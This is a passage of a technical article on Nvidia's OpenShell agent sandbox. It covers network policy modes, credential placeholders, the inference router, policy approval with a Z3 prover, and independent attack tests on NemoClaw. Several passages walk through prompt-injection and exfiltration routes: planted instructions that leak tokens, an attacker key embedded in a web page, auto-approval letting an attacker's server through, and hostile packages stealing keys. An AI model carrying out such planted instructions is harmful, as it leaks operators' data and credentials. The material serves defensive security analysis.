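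| `gh` contacts uploads.github.com, where GitHub receives files for software releases | No, the policy doesn't list this host | The check never happens | The proxy refuses the connection |

Nvidia's November tutorial includes a similar test with curl as the approved program. Before the operator adds a rule, the proxy rejects curl's request to GitHub with a 403 error. After the rule is added, the same request retrieves text from a GitHub test page. When curl then tries to create an issue, the proxy returns another 403.

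In the first refusal, the proxy never opens a connection to GitHub, and it logs the program, host and port. In the second, the proxy has read the request, so it also logs the method and full path, and its response to curl identifies the policy entry and the forbidden action. An agent can use that response to work out which permission it lacks and request a policy change.

### Audit and enforce

The `enforcement` line determines whether the proxy blocks a write, such as creating a GitHub issue. With `enforce`, GitHub never receives the request. With `audit`, the proxy logs a violation but forwards the request, so even under a "read-only" policy, GitHub creates the issue if the account that `gh` uses has permission.

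If the operator leaves the line out, OpenShell uses `audit`. This was the default in the June documentation. Nvidia's *Tutorials* page had reached version 0.1.8 by 12 November, and the security guide of 22 November still gives `audit` as the default. The setting applies only to the rules about requests. In both modes the proxy refuses connections to unlisted hosts and from unlisted programs.

Nvidia's reason is that operators should first "understand traffic patterns and verify that rules are correct", then switch to `enforce` when the rules match the access they intended. This makes some sense because few people know in advance every request that a tool like `gh` makes, and a rule that is slightly too strict can stop an agent halfway through a long job. In audit mode, the agent can work normally while the operator checks the log for requests the rules would have blocked.

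That is a good argument for having an audit mode, but a weaker one for making it the default. Nvidia does the opposite for connections. OpenShell blocks them all from the start, and Nvidia tells operators to use the log of refusals to find entries missing from the policy. The same method would work for requests. An agent can encounter a planted instruction during its trial period as easily as afterwards, and in audit mode the operator would learn from the log only what the agent had already done.

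The default is also easy to overlook, and Nvidia itself appears to have overlooked it. The full example at the end of its schema reference has an entry for GitHub and one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Both have `access: read-only`, but only the GitHub entry has `enforcement: enforce`. According to Nvidia's description of the default, the npm entry would therefore run in audit mode. If an agent with an npm login tried to publish a package, OpenShell would log the request but not block it.

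OpenShell logs all policy events at the "info" level, however serious they are. An operator who displays only warnings and errors, as many do to reduce noise, will see no violations and may conclude that the rules are working.

Until Nvidia changes the default, it is safer to include `enforcement: enforce` in every entry that has request rules and to remove it only for a deliberate trial.

### GraphQL

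The example policy's read-only preset blocks some harmless reads. Many `gh` commands, including the one that lists a project's issues, use GraphQL instead of GitHub's REST interface. GraphQL is a query language in which a program describes the data it wants in the body of the request. The preset blocks POST requests, and `gh` sends all its GraphQL requests as POSTs to the path `/graphql`, whether they read or write.

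In April, OpenShell could inspect only REST requests. The April edition of *Customize Sandbox Policies* worked around this limit by allowing POST requests to `/graphql` in an otherwise restricted GitHub policy. That made `gh` work, but it also allowed every change GitHub offers through GraphQL, because the proxy couldn't inspect the request body.

By late May, Nvidia had added GraphQL rules, as an earlier edition of the schema documents. The proxy now reads the body and sorts each request into queries, which read, and mutations, which write. An operator can fix the example with a second item under `endpoints`:

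```yaml
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        path: /graphql
        protocol: graphql
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
```

Here `read-only` allows queries and blocks mutations. More detailed rules can name individual operations, for example to let an agent create issues but never delete a project. Some programs save bandwidth by sending only a code that stands for a query already stored on the server. The proxy can't classify such a request, so it blocks the request unless the operator has registered the code and its query.

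### Other kinds of traffic

The `protocol` line determines how much of each request the proxy examines. The checks on program, host, port and internal addresses apply in every row.

| `protocol` | What the proxy checks in each request | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| No line | That a web request names the same host as the connection | Method, path and contents |
| `tcp` | Nothing | Everything the program sends |
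| `rest` | Method, path and, if the operator wants, values in the web address | The body of the request |
| `graphql` | Query or mutation, the operation's name and the main fields | The values given to those fields |
| `websocket` | The path of the opening request, and whether the agent may send text messages | The text itself, unless it is GraphQL |
| `mcp` | The kind of message and the name of the tool | The tool's inputs and the server's replies |

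If an entry has no `protocol` line, the proxy checks only the connection. Nvidia uses such an entry to let pip, Python's installer, download packages, where the operator may not mind which files it fetches. For an API like GitHub's, the same kind of entry would allow every method and path. In June, the proxy passed this traffic on without reading it. It now decrypts the traffic and compares the host names, which blocks requests to other sites on a shared server.

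`tcp` is for programs that don't use web requests, mainly database tools, and it works only on Docker and Podman. OpenShell doesn't properly parse SQL, the language of most databases, so it can't restrict an agent to read-only access. The operator has to do that in the database itself. Nvidia also warns against using wildcards with `tcp`, because a program may look up any host name that the policy matches, and the name can contain data. If the policy allows `*.example.com`, a program could put stolen text in the first part of the name, and whoever runs the name servers for example.com would receive it even if no connection followed.

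A WebSocket connection begins with one web request and then stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The proxy checks the opening request and can block the agent from sending text messages afterwards. It checks the contents of messages against rules only if they are GraphQL.

The newest type of rule covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent calls a tool on an MCP server by sending the tool's name and inputs. As with GraphQL, every call goes to the same address with the same method, so REST rules can't distinguish searching the web from sending an email. Nvidia's *Set Up MCP Servers* indicates that the MCP rules existed by version 0.0.72. The schema of 25 May didn't have them yet, so they probably arrived in early summer.

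With MCP rules, an operator can allow the tools `search_web` and `create_issue` and deny `send_email`. The policy must also allow two opening messages, or the agent can't start a session. The proxy checks only a tool's name, so a policy that allows a tool to run database queries also allows a query that deletes the database. The server's author chooses the names, and a tool called `read_status` may do more than read. The proxy doesn't inspect the server's replies, so an instruction planted in one of them still reaches the model.

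MCP rules also need their own host and port. When several items in a policy cover the same request, the proxy allows it if any of them does, so a broad REST rule could allow a tool call that the MCP rules deny. The `policy update` command doesn't let users put both kinds of rule on the same host and port, but anyone whose policy did so before this check existed has to fix it by hand.

After these rules allow a request, OpenShell can pass it to middleware, extra programs that inspect, change or block the data in the request's body, which the rules don't examine. Companies can connect their own programs. If one fails, the proxy blocks the request unless the operator has chosen otherwise. As of September, OpenShell came with one built-in example, which removes text that looks like an access key beginning with "sk-". Operators couldn't give it other patterns to search for, and Nvidia doesn't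 guarantee that it will catch every key.

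## How OpenShell handles credentials and calls to AI models

Most online services identify a program by a key or token, a long string that works like a password. The GitHub policy above lets `gh` reach the site, but `gh` must also send the account owner's token to read a private project. If the agent holds that token, a planted instruction can make it paste the token into an email or a public comment, and anyone who finds it can use the owner's account from another computer. OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead, and the proxy replaces it with the real token as the request leaves.

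### How a placeholder becomes a key

The operator first registers the key with the gateway as a "provider", Nvidia's word for a named record that holds the credentials for one service. This command registers an Anthropic key for Claude Code:

`openshell provider create --name my-claude --type claude --from-existing`

The last option copies the key from the operator's terminal settings. When the operator lists the providers, OpenShell shows the names of the keys but not their values.

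According to *Providers*, an Nvidia architecture document from April, the supervisor fetches the keys when a sandbox starts and keeps them in its own memory. The agent gets an environment variable with the usual name, `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, but its value is the placeholder `openshell:resolve:env:ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Claude Code puts this placeholder in its requests where the key would go, and the proxy replaces it with the real key just before forwarding them.

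The proxy replaces placeholders in a request's headers and web address. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's token in the address. The proxy also replaces placeholders in request bodies and WebSocket messages if the operator turns this on for an endpoint. If it finds a placeholder it can't resolve, it blocks the request.

Some software needs the real key. Slack's software, for instance, checks a token's format before using it, and other programs use a key to calculate a signature without sending the key. In April, laitingsheng (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed letting operators pass the real key to the agent in such cases. Nvidia has dealt with the signature problem for Amazon's cloud service by having the proxy sign the requests. In its September documentation, Nvidia offers no option for handing over real keys and still states that the agent never sees them.

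For services that issue temporary tokens, such as Microsoft's and Google's, the gateway can keep the long-lived secret and send the supervisor only the current token. Someone who broke into the supervisor would get a token that soon expires.

### What changed between March and September

Nvidia's early descriptions were confusing. Nvidia's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), published two days after the launch, says the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables" but never handles the real values. In April, Nvidia's README still said that OpenShell injected credentials as environment variables and didn't mention placeholders, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the agent had the keys.

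The variables described in the April architecture document contain placeholders, so OpenShell used placeholders by April at the latest. It's unclear from Nvidia's wording in March whether the first release did too.

A more important change came later. In May, the proxy would replace a placeholder with the real key in any request it could read, as long as the policy allowed the destination site. Suppose an agent could access GitHub and a discussion forum. A planted instruction could have told it to send its GitHub placeholder to the forum. The proxy would have replaced the placeholder with the real token, and the forum's owner would have received it, even though the agent never saw it. Nvidia's *Providers v2* listed restricting where keys could go as future work.

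Nvidia had added the restriction by September. According to that month's edition of Nvidia's *Providers*, the proxy now makes two independent checks before it inserts a stored key. The network policy must allow the program to make the request, and the key must belong to the requested host, port and path. The built-in GitHub profile ties its tokens to api.github.com and github.com. If the agent sends a GitHub placeholder anywhere else, the proxy returns a 403 error with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`, even if the policy allows the site. Versions from the spring lack this restriction, which is reason enough to upgrade.

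The restriction also created work for operators. In May, they could store a key for any unlisted service under the type `generic`. OpenShell now activates such a key only after the operator supplies a profile, because it cannot otherwise determine where the key belongs.

Placeholders prevent the agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. While the sandbox runs, the agent can do anything that both the policy and the account allow. The proxy also doesn't remove keys from replies, so a service that repeats the caller's key would reveal it to the agent.

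### A model call, step by step

OpenShell has a separate path for an agent's calls to its model, which Nvidia calls the privacy router. In Nvidia's architecture diagram, the router is a separate component beside the supervisor, and the proxy passes model calls to it. The operator sets it up with one command:

`openshell inference set --provider nvidia-prod --model nvidia/nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b`

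The operator configures the harness to send its model calls to `https://inference.local`, an address that works only inside the sandbox. "Inference" means running a model to get an answer. Many harnesses won't start without a key, so Nvidia suggests entering "unused" as the key.

As of June, Nvidia's *Inference Routing* and the project's architecture notes described a call like this:

1. The harness sends its request to inference.local.
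2. The proxy recognises the address and decrypts the request, as it does with other web traffic.
3. The proxy checks that the configured provider supports this type of request, such as a chat message, and refuses it otherwise.
4. The router removes the harness's key and all of its headers except a few that the provider needs.
5. The router replaces the model name in the request with the operator's choice and adds the operator's key.
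6. The router forwards the request to the model, and the reply returns through the proxy.

The harness cannot choose which model answers its requests. In one of Nvidia's code examples, the program requests a model called "anything" and gets the one the operator has set. If the operator changes the setting, running sandboxes switch within about five seconds.

The model can run on an outside service, such as Anthropic's or Nvidia's, or on the operator's own hardware through a program like Ollama or LM Studio. A model on the operator's laptop is easy to use when the gateway runs on the same laptop. If the gateway is on a remote server, the address Nvidia recommends for local models, `host.openshell.internal`, points to that server, so the operator would need to build a separate connection back to the laptop.

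The proxy handles these calls before it consults the network policy. In April, pimlock pointed out in the design discussion *Improvements to inference routing* that the calls also skip the check on the calling program. Any program in any sandbox on the gateway can therefore use the model, including a script the agent has just written. This makes setup simple, but a runaway script could run up a large bill on the operator's account. It also means two sandboxes on one gateway can't use different models through inference.local.

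### Whether the router reads prompts

Nvidia's launch post gave a different impression. Nvidia wrote that the privacy router "keeps sensitive context on-device" with open models, uses frontier models such as Claude and GPT "only when policy allows", and routes requests according to the operator's cost and privacy policy. This sounds like software that examines each prompt, keeps confidential ones on the device and sends the rest to a stronger model.

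Nvidia's *About Inference Routing*, published in launch week, specified one provider and one model for all sandboxes on a gateway, and the June edition kept that rule. The router reads each request so it can change the model name and key, but the prompt's contents don't affect where the request goes.

In the April discussion, pimlock described routing by content as a longer-term aim. It would first require support for several providers at once, which Nvidia still listed as unfinished in May. According to the same discussion, the router was originally meant to serve a local model that the operator managed, which helps explain its name. Outside models came later, for people without suitable hardware.

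Nvidia's launch description presented a plan as a finished feature. The description is accurate only if "policy" means the single setting the operator has chosen. Few readers would have understood it that way, particularly since Nvidia included the router among the parts it was "delivering today".

Two later products come closer to the description, but neither fully matches it. One is OpenShell's middleware. Nvidia's *Supervisor Middleware* describes it as allowing, blocking or changing traffic, not as choosing a model. Middleware runs after the network policy check, and calls to inference.local skip that check, so an operator who wants to filter prompts with middleware should test that it receives them.

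The other product is NeMo Switchyard, a library that Nvidia announced in August. *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* (Patience, 2026) describes it as selecting the model for each step of an agent's work. Nvidia promotes it mainly as a way to save money. According to Nvidia, the finance company Ramp used it to match a frontier model on a coding benchmark at 58% lower cost. Switchyard is separate from OpenShell. However, OpenShell accepts any model server that uses OpenAI's request format, so an operator could presumably put a routing service behind inference.local.

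### How much privacy each route gives

| Where the agent sends its model calls | Who receives the prompts | Who chooses the model |
|---|---|---|
| inference.local, with a model on the operator's hardware | Only the operator | The operator |
| inference.local, with an outside company's model | That company | The operator |
| Directly to an outside company, under a network rule | That company | The agent or its harness |

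A local model keeps model calls private because the prompts never leave the operator's machines. But the agent can still send the same material to any site the policy allows.

When an agent uses an outside model, OpenShell's privacy router protects the operator's key and removes stray headers, but it still forwards the text of the prompt to the model company. If the agent reads a confidential contract, the contract may stay in its context and be sent again with every later call. OpenShell can't control whether the company stores the contract, which depends on the operator's agreement with that company.

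Routing by content would let an operator use a frontier model for non-confidential work and a local one for the rest, but it would be hard to do well. The software would have to recognise confidential material in any form, including a summary or a translation, and keep every call local while that material remained in the context. A fixed route to a local model avoids these problems because the software does not have to judge what is confidential, so it is the better choice for anyone with strict confidentiality requirements. The drawback is that the local model must also handle tasks that a frontier model would do better.

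### How a network rule can undo the protection

An operator can defeat much of this by listing a model company's host, such as api.anthropic.com or api.openai.com, in the network policy. The agent can then bypass inference.local and contact the company directly. Nvidia warned in its June security guide that an agent could do this with a stolen or hardcoded key, and told operators not to add these hosts.

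This mistake is easy to make because the operator may already be a customer of the company and see no harm in letting the agent reach its host. But the network rule allows connections to that host regardless of whose account the agent uses. An attacker could open an account with the same company and put that account's key in a web page, with instructions for the agent to upload its files to the account. Because the key is real rather than a placeholder, the checks on stored credentials don't apply. If the company's service lets customers store files, the attacker could then download the operator's documents. This attack fails with inference.local because the router discards any key the agent supplies.

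A direct rule also lets prompts leave the operator's own systems. An operator might set inference.local to a local model and assume that all prompts stay there, while a harness with the usual settings continues to call the outside company.

Nvidia's own setup didn't follow the advice in its security guide. In its June list of supported agents, Nvidia wrote that Claude Code worked "out of the box" with direct access to Anthropic and that the default policy fully covered it, with inference.local as an alternative. For Codex, Nvidia told operators to write a policy that included OpenAI's hosts. An operator who ran `openshell sandbox create -- claude` therefore got the arrangement that the guide warned against. The placeholder still hid the operator's own key, but prompts went straight to Anthropic, and requests sent there could also use someone else's key.

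Because inference.local serves only one model, an agent that combines several, as AI-Q does, may need a network rule that allows direct access to the others. The operator can reduce the risk by limiting the rule to the paths the agent needs for model calls and blocking the paths for file uploads.

For an agent that needs only one model, the operator should point the harness at inference.local and remove every model company's host from the policy. Testing with curl isn't enough, because the policy may block curl but still allow Claude Code. The operator should also check the complete policy that OpenShell applies, not just their own file. If the gateway's `providers_v2_enabled` setting is on, each provider attached to a sandbox adds its own network rules, so an attached Anthropic provider could add Anthropic's host back.

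## How an agent's permissions are changed and checked during a run

At the launch, Nvidia argued that existing methods can give an agent only two of safety, capability and autonomy. OpenShell is meant to provide all three by starting an agent with few permissions and adding more as the job requires. Whether that works depends on how often a person has to step in and how well they can judge what a new permission allows.

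### What can change in a running sandbox

Nvidia's June security guide and its current overview separate the rules an operator can change during a run from those that need a new sandbox:

| Rules | Can they change during a run? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes | `openshell policy update` changes individual rules, and `openshell policy set` replaces the whole policy |
| Choice of model at inference.local | Yes | `openshell inference set` |
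| Stored credentials | Yes | The operator can attach, replace or withdraw them, but a program must restart to get a new environment variable |
| Files and processes | No | The operator destroys the sandbox and creates another |

The supervisor checks each network request as it leaves, so it can apply a new rule to the next one, but the kernel's limits on files and processes stay fixed once the agent starts.

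When OpenShell loads a new network policy, it closes reusable web connections, so the next web request has to pass the new rules. A raw connection, such as one to a database, keeps the permission it had when it opened. An operator who wants to cut off a misbehaving agent's database access should stop the sandbox, because removing the rule may leave the connection open.

### From a blocked request to a new rule

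Suppose an agent has read-only access to GitHub and tries to update a documentation file. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how the agent can get permission:

1. The proxy blocks the request and returns a 403 error with the program, host, method and path, and directions to a help file in the sandbox.
2. The agent reads the help file and the current policy. It can also look up recent refusals in the log.
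3. The agent sends a proposed rule to `http://policy.local`, an address that works only inside the sandbox.
4. The gateway stores the proposal as pending.
5. The operator approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox.
6. If the operator approves, the supervisor loads the new policy and the agent tries the request again.

In Nvidia's example, the proposed rule lets `gh` send PUT requests only to one repository's `docs` folder. An operator who finds a proposal too broad can reject it with a reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only." The agent receives the reason and can submit a narrower rule. While it waits for a decision, the agent holds a single web request open instead of calling its model repeatedly, so waiting uses no tokens.

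Nvidia wrote in the launch post that an agent could propose policy updates itself, but this feature was off by default in the May documentation. Operator approval was on by default, but it relied on rules that OpenShell drafted from refused requests, grouped by host, port and program. OpenShell can limit a draft to particular methods and paths only if it has samples of the requests. Otherwise it proposes access to the whole host. An agent's own proposals are usually narrower because it can copy the exact method and path from the error.

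Both kinds of proposal depend on a refusal. The default `audit` setting does not refuse a forbidden write to an approved host, so an agent has no reason to request permission for it.

An approved rule survives a sandbox restart and lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox or removes the rule. An agent that runs for weeks can therefore accumulate permissions for tasks it finished long ago. Nvidia suggests approvals for exploratory work and tells operators to use the policy file for hosts that an agent needs regularly.

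### Automatic approval

Operators could review fewer proposals if software approved the harmless ones. zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, submitted a draft code change for this in May. (zredlined is the GitHub name of Alexander Watson, who works on OpenShell.) It relies on the policy prover, the OpenShell component that uses formal logic to work out what a policy allows. The prover compares the policy before and after a proposed change and looks for four kinds of new access:

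| New access | Example |
|---|---|
| To a link-local address | The agent could contact the cloud service that gives machines their passwords |
| With a credential, through a protocol the proxy can't inspect | Git could reach a site for which OpenShell holds a token |
| With a credential, to a new host | curl could use the owner's GitHub account for the first time |
| With a credential, through a new method | curl could already read from GitHub and could now write to it |

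If the prover finds any of these, a person has to decide whether to approve the change. If it finds none and the operator has turned on automatic approval, the gateway approves the change. The prover doesn't score the risk, because a write to GitHub may be routine for one agent and suspicious for another.

zredlined demonstrated the system with Codex. Codex first needed a public file describing GitHub's interface. OpenShell held no credential for the site with the file, so the gateway approved access automatically, and the sandbox loaded the new rule 0.7 seconds after the proposal. Codex then tried to write a file to a repository with the owner's token. The proxy blocked it, the prover reported new access with a credential, and the gateway held the proposal for review. A script stood in for the reviewer and approved it. The write went through about 14 seconds after the refusal, though a human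 reviewer would probably have taken longer.

In its explanation to the reviewer, Codex requested access only for curl, but the prover reported that Codex's own program would also gain access. A reviewer who relied on the agent's explanation would have missed this.

But the four checks leave a serious gap. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to upload a private document to an attacker's server. OpenShell has no credential for that server, and the server isn't at a link-local address, so by zredlined's description, the gateway would approve the agent's request for access in about a second. The agent could then upload the document. Under manual approval, the proxy would block the upload unless a person approved the server.

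zredlined calls a change without findings "provably safe under the model", but the model doesn't include this danger. An operator who turned on automatic approval in this form would lose much of OpenShell's protection against data theft. The prover did have a relevant check in April, when zredlined, in *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, listed the detection of paths by which data could leave among its functions.

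### Proving that a policy stays within a boundary

An operator can close this gap by setting a limit that no approval may exceed. In June, zredlined's *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks* proposed that a company's security team write a maximum policy and that the prover compare every proposed policy with it. By October, Nvidia described the prover's job as comparing proposed policies with an "organization-defined ceiling".

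The prover uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It gives Z3 this statement:

`exists x: candidate_allows(x) AND NOT maximum_allows(x)`

Here x is one network action, made up of a program, host, port, protocol, method and path. The candidate is the policy as it would be after the change. If some action makes the statement true, the candidate exceeds the boundary, and Z3 returns that action as an example. If no action does, the candidate stays within the boundary.

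To write the statement, the prover turns each policy entry into conditions, such as "the program is `/usr/bin/gh`, the host is api.github.com and the method is GET". It turns wildcards into patterns, so Z3 can reason about every path that fits a pattern without trying each one. Ordinary tests can't do this. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that tests may fail to cover the infinite set of possible inputs, and that an AI agent can write a policy that passes the known tests but fails in real use. Google also uses Z3 to check rules in its own policy language.

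Suppose a company lets its agent download information from GitHub with either `gh` or curl, but wants only `gh` to have access to uploads.github.com. Its maximum policy allows three program-host pairs:

- `gh` and api.github.com
- `gh` and uploads.github.com
- curl and api.github.com

The agent starts with one entry, which lists `gh` and api.github.com. In the morning it needs curl for a download, so the operator edits the policy file to add curl to the entry. In the afternoon `gh` needs to upload a release, so the operator adds uploads.github.com to the same entry. Either change alone would stay within the boundary. But every program in an entry may reach every host in it, so the two changes together allow four pairs:

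| Program | api.github.com | uploads.github.com |
|---|---|---|
| `gh` | Within the boundary | Within the boundary |
| curl | Within the boundary | Exceeds the boundary |

Z3 would return curl connecting to uploads.github.com on port 443 as an action that the candidate policy allows but the maximum doesn't. The operator can fix the policy by putting `gh` and uploads.github.com in a separate entry.

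Separate entries solve this kind of problem in general, because if each entry allows only actions within the boundary, all of them together do too. In the example, merging the two grants allows actions outside the boundary, which a reviewer who looks at one change at a time can easily miss.

A proposal can also stay within the boundary but be much broader than the agent needs. If the proxy blocks a request to read one GitHub issue, the agent might propose access to all of a company's repositories. zredlined therefore suggested a second check, a "narrowness budget", which compares the proposal with the blocked request. A strict budget would limit each change to one program, one host and the method that the proxy blocked. Broader proposals would go to a person. The boundary would still be needed, because a proposal for access to a single server run by an attacker can be narrow.

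### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers only the parts of a policy that the prover models. zredlined (2026) reported in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* that the June experiment handled ordinary connections, REST requests and WebSockets, but not yet deny rules, GraphQL, MCP tools, limits on values in a web address or IP address ranges. The prover returned "unsupported" for these and didn't approve the change.

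That is the right way to handle a gap, but it excluded some useful policies. For instance, a company couldn't have used the June prover to verify deny rules that stop a coding agent from approving its own work. Nvidia still limits its claim to "modeled permissions", which now include access that credential providers add. The action that zredlined defined for the boundary check has no fields for files or system calls, so this kind of proof covers only network access.

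The proof also doesn't cover what a service does with a request the policy allows. Suppose the boundary lets an agent create GitHub issues. The repository's owner may have set up a program that has permission to change code and runs whenever someone creates an issue. The agent could then trigger a code change that its policy forbids it to make, without exceeding the boundary.

Actions that each stay within the boundary can also do harm in sequence. An agent might have permission to read a private repository and to post on a public forum. If it copied the private code into a forum post, Z3 would find no violation, because the statement it checks covers only one action at a time. Similarly, one agent could read the code and pass it to an agent in a different sandbox that can post on the forum. The April roadmap listed reasoning about several agents in different sandboxes as future work.

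Nvidia has begun to change the policy language, partly to make proofs easier. On 9 November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an open language for access rules. One reason is that comparison of Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches a correct yes or no. For some other languages, a solver may run indefinitely or stop without an answer. Raman also sees Cedar as a step towards temporal policies, in which a rule can depend on what happened earlier. Such a policy could bar an agent from the forum after it has read private code.

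Finally, a proof about a policy doesn't show that the proxy enforces it correctly. The proxy might have a bug, or the operator might have left an entry in audit mode. The proof also doesn't check the boundary itself. If the security team sets one that allows more than it meant to, a policy can pass the check and still be unsafe.

### What the log records

OpenShell logs allowed and refused requests, proposals, decisions and policy changes in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events. Security products often use different names for the same information, so this format lets a company's monitoring software search OpenShell's records alongside those from its firewalls and servers. OpenShell can print the events as short lines of text or export them as JSON for other programs to read. Since version 0.1.7, Nvidia has supported only OCSF 1.8.0.

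In zredlined's demonstration, the log contained these events for the write to GitHub:

| Seconds after the refusal | Event | Information in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `HTTP:PUT DENIED` | Method, host, path and policy entry |
| 4.1 | `CONFIG:PROPOSED` | The proposed rule, its program and an identification number |
| 10.6 | `CONFIG:LOADED` | A hash of the new policy |
| 14.4 | `HTTP:PUT ALLOWED` | Method, host, path and policy entry |

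The hash helps an investigator work out which policy version was in force when the agent made a request. For an automatic approval, the log should also contain a `CONFIG:APPROVED` event that marks the decision as automatic and gives the source of that setting. The demonstration's output showed no approval events, possibly because the script printed only part of the log. A company that needs to know who approved a change should check that its own logs contain this event.

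Policy entry names can mislead an investigator. After the approval, the log recorded the successful write under an entry called `github_api_readonly`. The name no longer described the access, so the investigator would have to look up the entry's rules.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce and audit AI agent permissions* (2026) recommends keeping policy files in source control, the system programmers use to track and review changes to code. This gives a company a reviewed history of the permissions it intended to grant. Approvals during a run change the sandbox's policy but not the original file. When the operator destroys the sandbox, the next one starts from the original file, and the agent may have to request the same permissions again.

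### Whether this escapes the trade-off

OpenShell reduces interruptions because an operator approves a type of action once, whereas an agent that asks before every step might need approval for the same action repeatedly. For a job with predictable needs, such as a nightly report from the same three services, the operator can settle the permissions in the first few runs and then leave the agent alone. Such an agent can have all three qualities Nvidia describes to a useful degree.

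The trade-off returns when an agent's needs are hard to predict. A research or coding agent keeps encountering new sites and tools, and under manual approval each one can stop the job until somebody responds, which may not be until morning if the agent is running overnight. The operator can avoid these delays with a broad policy, but then the agent has more ways to leak data or cause damage.

Frequent requests also make careless approval more likely. Watson's *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (2026) includes a section on why permission review "breaks at agent scale". ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow* describes a separate web interface for OpenShell with an "Approve All" button that accepts every pending request at once, which makes careless approval easy. Nvidia's documentation gives no figures on how many requests agents make or how often reviewers notice a bad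 one, so it's hard to know how much safety manual approval adds.

A maximum policy is the more promising part of the design, because it gives the hardest decisions to people who can make them without an agent waiting. A security team can write one such policy for hundreds of agents, and a tired reviewer can't approve anything outside it. But the team has to anticipate what the agents will need and update the policy as their work changes. If the policy is too narrow, agents will still get stuck. And a valid proof won't stop an agent from publishing confidential files if the policy allows a public site where anyone can post.

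## What OpenShell leaves unprotected, and Nvidia's separate hardware monitor

Nvidia's launch claim that an agent in OpenShell can't leak private data "even if compromised" can fail in three ways. The agent can do harm with permissions it is supposed to have. An attacker can exploit a fault in OpenShell or the kernel beneath it. Or the operator can write a policy that allows too much.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

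*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026), published in April, reports two attacks on an agent in NemoClaw, carried out for the security company Lasso. In both, the user asked for an ordinary programming project and the agent installed third-party software containing hostile code. In one, the code sent out a file containing the user's OpenClaw credentials and API keys. In the other, it repeatedly sent out a record of recent commands, and it changed the agent's standing instructions so that later sessions would also be affected.

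OpenShell enforced its policy correctly in both tests. The data left through services that the policy allowed because a programming agent has to download packages and work with sites like GitHub. OpenClaw has some checks of its own, but in the first test it warned the user only after the data had left, and in the second it didn't warn the user at all.

Nvidia told Pearl that the attacks fell outside its vulnerability programme, and that NemoClaw uses sandboxes "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl replied that the sandbox hadn't limited the impact of these attacks. Nvidia is right that there was no bug to fix, since every control worked as its operator had configured it. But the attacks still exposed keys, and the launch claim was about leaks.

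Those keys were in plain text in OpenClaw's own settings file, inside the sandbox. OpenShell's placeholders protect only the keys that an operator registers with the gateway, so a second copy in the harness's settings leaves a key exposed. Pearl tested an early alpha version, and later versions may store keys differently, but an operator can check by searching the sandbox for keys, which takes a minute.

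Narrower network rules would also help. A rule that allows all of GitHub allows every account on it, including an attacker's. An operator can limit REST writes to the company's own repositories. GraphQL writes are harder to limit this way because OpenShell doesn't check the values in them, such as the target repository, so it's safer to block them unless the agent needs them. Even under a read-only rule, a program can leak some data by putting it in the web address it requests, though the attacker would then need access to the receiving server's records.

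### Independent tests of NemoClaw

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) tested NemoClaw and three other agents with 16 attacks. Each agent ran with the recommended default settings in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every attack. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded what the agent did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's replies. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries.

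All 16 attacks worked on plain OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw:

| What the attacks targeted | Successful attacks on NemoClaw |
|---|---|
| Control over the commands and code the agent runs | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, between skills, and of the agent's memory | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's program files, settings, credentials and system prompt | 1 of 5 |
| Web access and messages to strangers | 1 of 2 |
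| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 |

The five attacks that failed are the ones OpenShell is designed to stop. NemoClaw prevented changes to the agent's program files and settings, kept credentials and environment variables from the attacker, and blocked requests to arbitrary websites. Most of the successful attacks stayed inside OpenClaw, for instance when one chat user read another's session. OpenShell treats everything in a sandbox as one agent, so it cannot separate two people who share a sandbox. Nvidia documents NemoClaw for a single trusted operator, and this result is a good reason to follow that limit strictly.

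The attack on the logs affected the agent's own files, so after an incident an investigator should start from OpenShell's log, which the default policy doesn't let the agent change.

In a larger test, attacks succeeded almost as often on NemoClaw as on OpenClaw. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 406 attack tasks run on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with more defences and fewer features. Averaged over five AI models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between OpenClaw and NemoClaw. On NemoClaw, the success rate was 69.7% with GPT-5.4 and 20.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

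But the test tells us little about OpenShell. Niu and colleagues describe NemoClaw as adding only a separation between user accounts, a description that leaves out OpenShell's file and network rules. The version number they give, 2026.3.11, looks like one of OpenClaw's, since NemoClaw's own versions at the time began with 0.0. The benchmark also avoided real network traffic. A simulated Google tool wrote outgoing messages to a local file, and the researchers searched that file, the agent's replies, its memory and its logs for marked passwords. Network rules could hardly have blocked leaks of that kind, even if they were switched on. (One of the authors works at Nvidia, so the test isn't fully independent either.)

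Neither group tried to break out through the kernel or take over OpenShell's supervisor. There seems to be no such independent test of the design Nvidia introduced in the autumn, which runs the supervisor outside the sandbox. For now, the evidence on how well OpenShell confines a determined attacker comes mainly from Nvidia's security advisories.

### Security flaws in OpenShell

On 25 August, Nvidia published six flaws in OpenShell. The severity scores use the industry's standard scale, which runs from 0 to 10.

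| Flaw | Score | What an attacker might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| An escape from the sandbox | 9.9 | Run code and gain privileges on the host |
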